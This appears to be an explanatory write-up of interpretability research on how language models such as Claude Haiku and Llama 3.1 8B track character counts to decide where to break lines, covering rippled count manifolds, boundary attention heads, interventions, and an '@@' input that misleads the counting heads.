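Anthropic researchers removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

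### Finding latents that track the count

The researchers began with probes and activation swaps and made little progress. They were training one-dimensional probes for quantities that mixed position in the line with line width, and they did not expect the model to store the width only at newlines.

The researchers found the missing variables using a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers with one dictionary. This one had ten million latents. From it they built an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the output on one prompt. Two of the latents active on "called" seemed to respond to positions 35–55 and 45–65 in the line.

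The researchers could not identify the others from example texts alone, because dozens of latents looked vaguely related to newlines. They averaged each latent's activation at every character count in the wrapped prose. Ten latents had activations that rose and fell smoothly, each over its own range of counts, and the ranges widened as the count grew. Two of the ten latents were active at most counts.

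Sparse dictionaries tend to split a curve this way. The split was less arbitrary than usual here because dictionaries of three sizes divided the counts in much the same way, although some latents split further by line width. All of this evidence comes from activations.

### From ten latents to one curve

The hidden states after layer 2 (counting from 0) were then averaged separately for each count from 1 to 150. The top six principal components capture 95% of the variance in these 150 averages. The averages form a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Rebuilding the hidden states from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors.

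A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but this isn't evidence that the count is represented along a single direction. Probes that classified tokens by count, with 150 possible values, were typically off by about five characters, so the count is somewhat imprecise on individual tokens.

The plot alone is weak evidence, because the helix could be a phantom oscillation. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a replication in open models, used text wrapped at 150 characters and estimated that the curve in Llama 3.1 8B completes one turn in about 155 characters. Smoothness alone could produce a single slow turn over the range of the data. Evidence that the model uses the curve has to come from weights and interventions.

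### Why the curve ripples

The cosine between the average vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again beyond that. The researchers call this pattern *ringing*.

It follows from having too few dimensions. Suppose each count should resemble its neighbours and be orthogonal to all the others. With 150 counts, this could take up to 150 dimensions. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the largest eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, and for values on a ring these are the slow waves. If the ideal similarity is a very narrow peak, keeping a constant and two harmonics gives

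s(θ) = (1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5,

where θ is the angle between two values on the ring:

| Angle θ | 0° | 72° | 105° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

The similarity dips and rises again away from the peak because the fast waves that would have flattened the curve there are missing. The points lie on a rippled loop in space.

A simple physical model produces the same ripples without any eigenvectors. It places 100 particles on a sphere in six dimensions and numbers them around a ring. Each particle attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. With some friction, the particles settle into a rippled curve whose similarities show two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions strengthens the ripples. In three dimensions the curve looks like the seam of a baseball.

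The force law is worth checking before rebuilding the simulation. The published formula makes the pull between particles d places apart proportional to 1 − (d − 1)/2, so particles more than three places apart push each other away.

One prediction of the model holds in Haiku, where the ringing grows from layer 0 to layer 3 as the probes' responses to the count become more sharply peaked. But the simulation involves no text or training, so it shows only that crowding is enough to cause ripples. The next stage of the mechanism also needs a single matrix that slides the whole curve along itself, and the simulation's curves generally don't have one. A curve made of sine and cosine waves has such a matrix, because moving every point along by one count rotates the plane of each wave by a fixed angle. Such waves described Haiku's curve almost as well as principal components did, explaining at most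 10% less of the variance.

### Changing the count

The researchers ran two interventions to test whether later layers use the count. In the first, they set the top principal components of the averages to zero in one early layer and, for comparison, removed random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline.

In the second, they replaced the count of 42 at the end of the aluminum prompt with another count c:

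h − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where each μ is the average hidden state for that count. They did this in three adjacent early layers, at both "called" and the word before it, whose count they kept six characters lower for consistency. Replacing only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Other features could share those six dimensions, but the researchers consider this less likely than usual because nearly every token has a character count and superposition works best for features that are rarely active. The small effect on tokens other than newlines supports their view.

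Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the removal in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, where three components held 96.8% of the variance among the averages. At a width of 150, removing these components made the model break the line an average of 22.5 characters too early, up from 7.6. Removing random three-dimensional subspaces had almost no effect.

Removing three probe directions, two fitted to a circle and one to the count itself, did little harm at widths up to 150, even though the probes had been fitted to the same variable. This is probably because probes give directions for reading the count, not the directions in which the model writes it.

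### Comparing the count with the line width

At newline tokens, a separate set of latents responds to the length of the line that has just ended. An attention head can therefore find the remaining space by comparing the count in its query at the current token with the width in its key at an earlier newline.

A simplified case shows how. Put count i at the angle ωi on a circle and width k at the angle ωk. If the head's query-key matrix rotates one circle by ωε, the score is

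cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. Storing both numbers along single directions would not work. The score would then be proportional to i × k, which rises steadily along the line with no peak near the end. With ten characters left, it would be 2,000 for a width of 50 and 9,000 for a width of 100.

The researchers found these heads, which they call *boundary heads*, by following the attribution graph. They then trained 150 probes for the count and 150 for the width, and multiplied the probe vectors by a head's query and key matrices. Before the multiplication, each count was most similar to the equal width, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count matched a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. This test uses both the model's weights and directions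 learned from its activations. The products also show ringing, but the softmax keeps the smaller peaks from drawing much attention.

One boundary head is not enough, because its output can be nearly the same at two distances from the edge. The first head's output barely distinguishes 5 remaining characters from 17. Three heads with different offsets cover for one another:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
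|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the sum of the outputs is an evenly spaced curve. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. Two principal components capture 92% of the sum's variance, and the researchers repeated both interventions on this two-dimensional subspace. Removing the subspace mainly affected newlines, as before, and substituting a different number of remaining characters in the aluminum prompt changed the probability of a newline.

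### Does the next word fit?

The remaining space matters only in relation to the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, the average hidden states for each number of characters remaining, r, and those for each next-word length, n, lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Both sets of averages were only slightly curved.

This arrangement lets a flat boundary separate "break" from "continue". Let u be a direction that reads r and w one that reads n. The line should break when n is larger than r, and (w − u)·h measures the difference. If both numbers were added along one shared direction, three characters left with an eight-letter word would give the same total as eight characters left with a three-letter word.

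A flat boundary fitted to the averages predicted newlines in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. This evidence comes from activations and does not fully explain the decision. The averages were computed as if the model were planning the word that actually came next, and the boundary does not show what happens when a word consists of several tokens. The dictionary latents are consistent with this result. Some late latents are active only when the next word is too long to fit, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others are active when the word just fits, and they lower that probability.

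Haiku does not seem to use a more general rule that moves probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit. Removing the newlines from a prompt considerably changed the distribution of predicted words at the end of the line.

### How several heads build the curve

The count is built from token lengths, which the embeddings encode. Averaging the embeddings at each token length from 1 to 14 characters gives another rippled circle, with 70% of the variance in three components. Attention heads then add up the lengths. Their outputs affect the count representation four times as much as the MLPs do, so the analysis leaves out the MLPs.

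A single head could count the characters in a line by attending to the last newline and moving a fixed share of its attention to each token that follows. If it writes nothing for the newline and an amount proportional to length for each token, its output grows along a ray. This method stops working once no attention is left on the newline, and it can't produce a curved representation.

Several heads can together produce a curve if their outputs start and stop growing at different points. Suppose one head's output grows along direction a for the first 30 characters and then stays constant, while a second head's output starts growing along direction b at character 30. Their sum moves along a, then turns a corner and moves along b. More heads with overlapping ranges would round off the corners.

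The heads in layer 0 behave roughly like this. Each attends only to the last newline for its first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The head that the researchers describe in most detail attends to the newline for about four tokens:

| Where the head attends | What it writes |
|---|---|
| Only the newline | Raises counts of 5–20, lowers 30–80 |
| Only recent tokens | A count of about 40, from roughly eight tokens of five characters |
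| Recent tokens that are short | Also raises 10–35 and lowers counts above 40 |
| Recent tokens that are long | The reverse of the row above |

When the head attends partly to the newline, its output lies between these cases. The method amounts to counting tokens, multiplying by an average token length and correcting for unusually short or long tokens.

The summed output of five heads in layer 0 predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97. Heads in layer 1 take the layer 0 estimate as input, so their outputs are already curved, and they make the estimate more precise. The evidence for this stage comes from attention patterns, head outputs and weights. Removing the heads one at a time would show how much the count depends on each.

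A partly different set of heads measures the line width. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three uses. Switching this head off would therefore disturb more than line breaking, and someone who studied it only on wrapped text would get its function wrong.

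### Inputs that mislead the counter

On a wider range of text, some counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the characters "@@" instead. These characters mark the start of a section in a *git diff*, a listing of changes to code, where it can make sense to start counting from a different place.

They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. As predicted, the heads attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79.

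*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* also reports a test of how specific this effect is. Of 180 two-character strings inserted at the same positions, most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, and the newline remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it much more were mostly code-related strings or separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to lower the newline's probability more.

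The trick also worked on prompts that ask directly which of two lines is shorter. Inserting "@@" changed the model's answer, unless the text after it was longer than the other line. We would expect this if the model had started counting at "@@".

This is strong evidence because the researchers chose the string based on the heads' behaviour on other text, and it then worked on a new input. But code symbols could also make the model less sure that it is reading wrapped prose. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving "@@" in place would distinguish between the two explanations.

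### Does the exact shape matter?

Todd and colleagues tested the account by training Llama 3.1 8B on the curve itself. They gave the model a small adapter and trained it to place the average hidden state for each count on an ideal helix, without telling it where newlines belonged. Training used widths up to 150, and the errors below are averages over widths up to 300:

| Change to the model | Average error in characters |
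|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Copy in the helix coordinates from a trained model | 12.9 |
| Train an ideal helix in a random three-dimensional subspace | 10.6 |
| Train a linear probe's reading to equal the count | 7.9 |
| Train an ideal helix in the subspace fitted to the count | 7.3 |
| Train on correct line breaks | 4.6 |

Improving the count representation clearly helps, but a straight-line target did almost as well as the helix, so the shape accounts for little of the gain. Copying the sharpened helix into the original model recovered only 0.6 of the 6.2 characters that helix training gained, so the training must have changed something useful outside those three dimensions. Even copying the 1,024 directions in layer 5 that had changed most recovered only 68% of the gain.

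### Other models and other tasks

Similar curves appear in several open models, though not always as early or in as many dimensions. In an entirely observational replication, T-Tech found the strongest linear signal in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% of newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%, so size alone does not explain which models learn the task. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more.

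The comparison between two curves also applies to other lengths. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 70B Instruct responds when asked for sentences with a set number of words. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches.

The same heads are active when the model has to infer the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, and the model was partway through a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually ended the third string near the shorter length. The heads' queries and keys lie on matching curves with the same ringing as in Haiku. A search through ordinary text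 found strong signals from these heads near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and lines of haiku.

All of these tasks involve an ordered length. The method depends on that order, first to average hidden states along a known scale and then to look for a matrix that shifts every value by the same amount. Countries and chemical elements have no obvious equivalent of "ten characters further on". Even in the line-breaking study, the researchers describe the choice of "aluminum" only through separate latents, without a curve or surface. They expect the geometric approach to be difficult for concepts that are hard to parametrise.

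Parts of the counting task are also unexplained. Haiku might take the line width from the longest earlier line or from an average that favours recent lines, but the study does not establish which. It leaves open how the model handles uncertainty about its count, documents whose width changes, and several plausible next words of different lengths.
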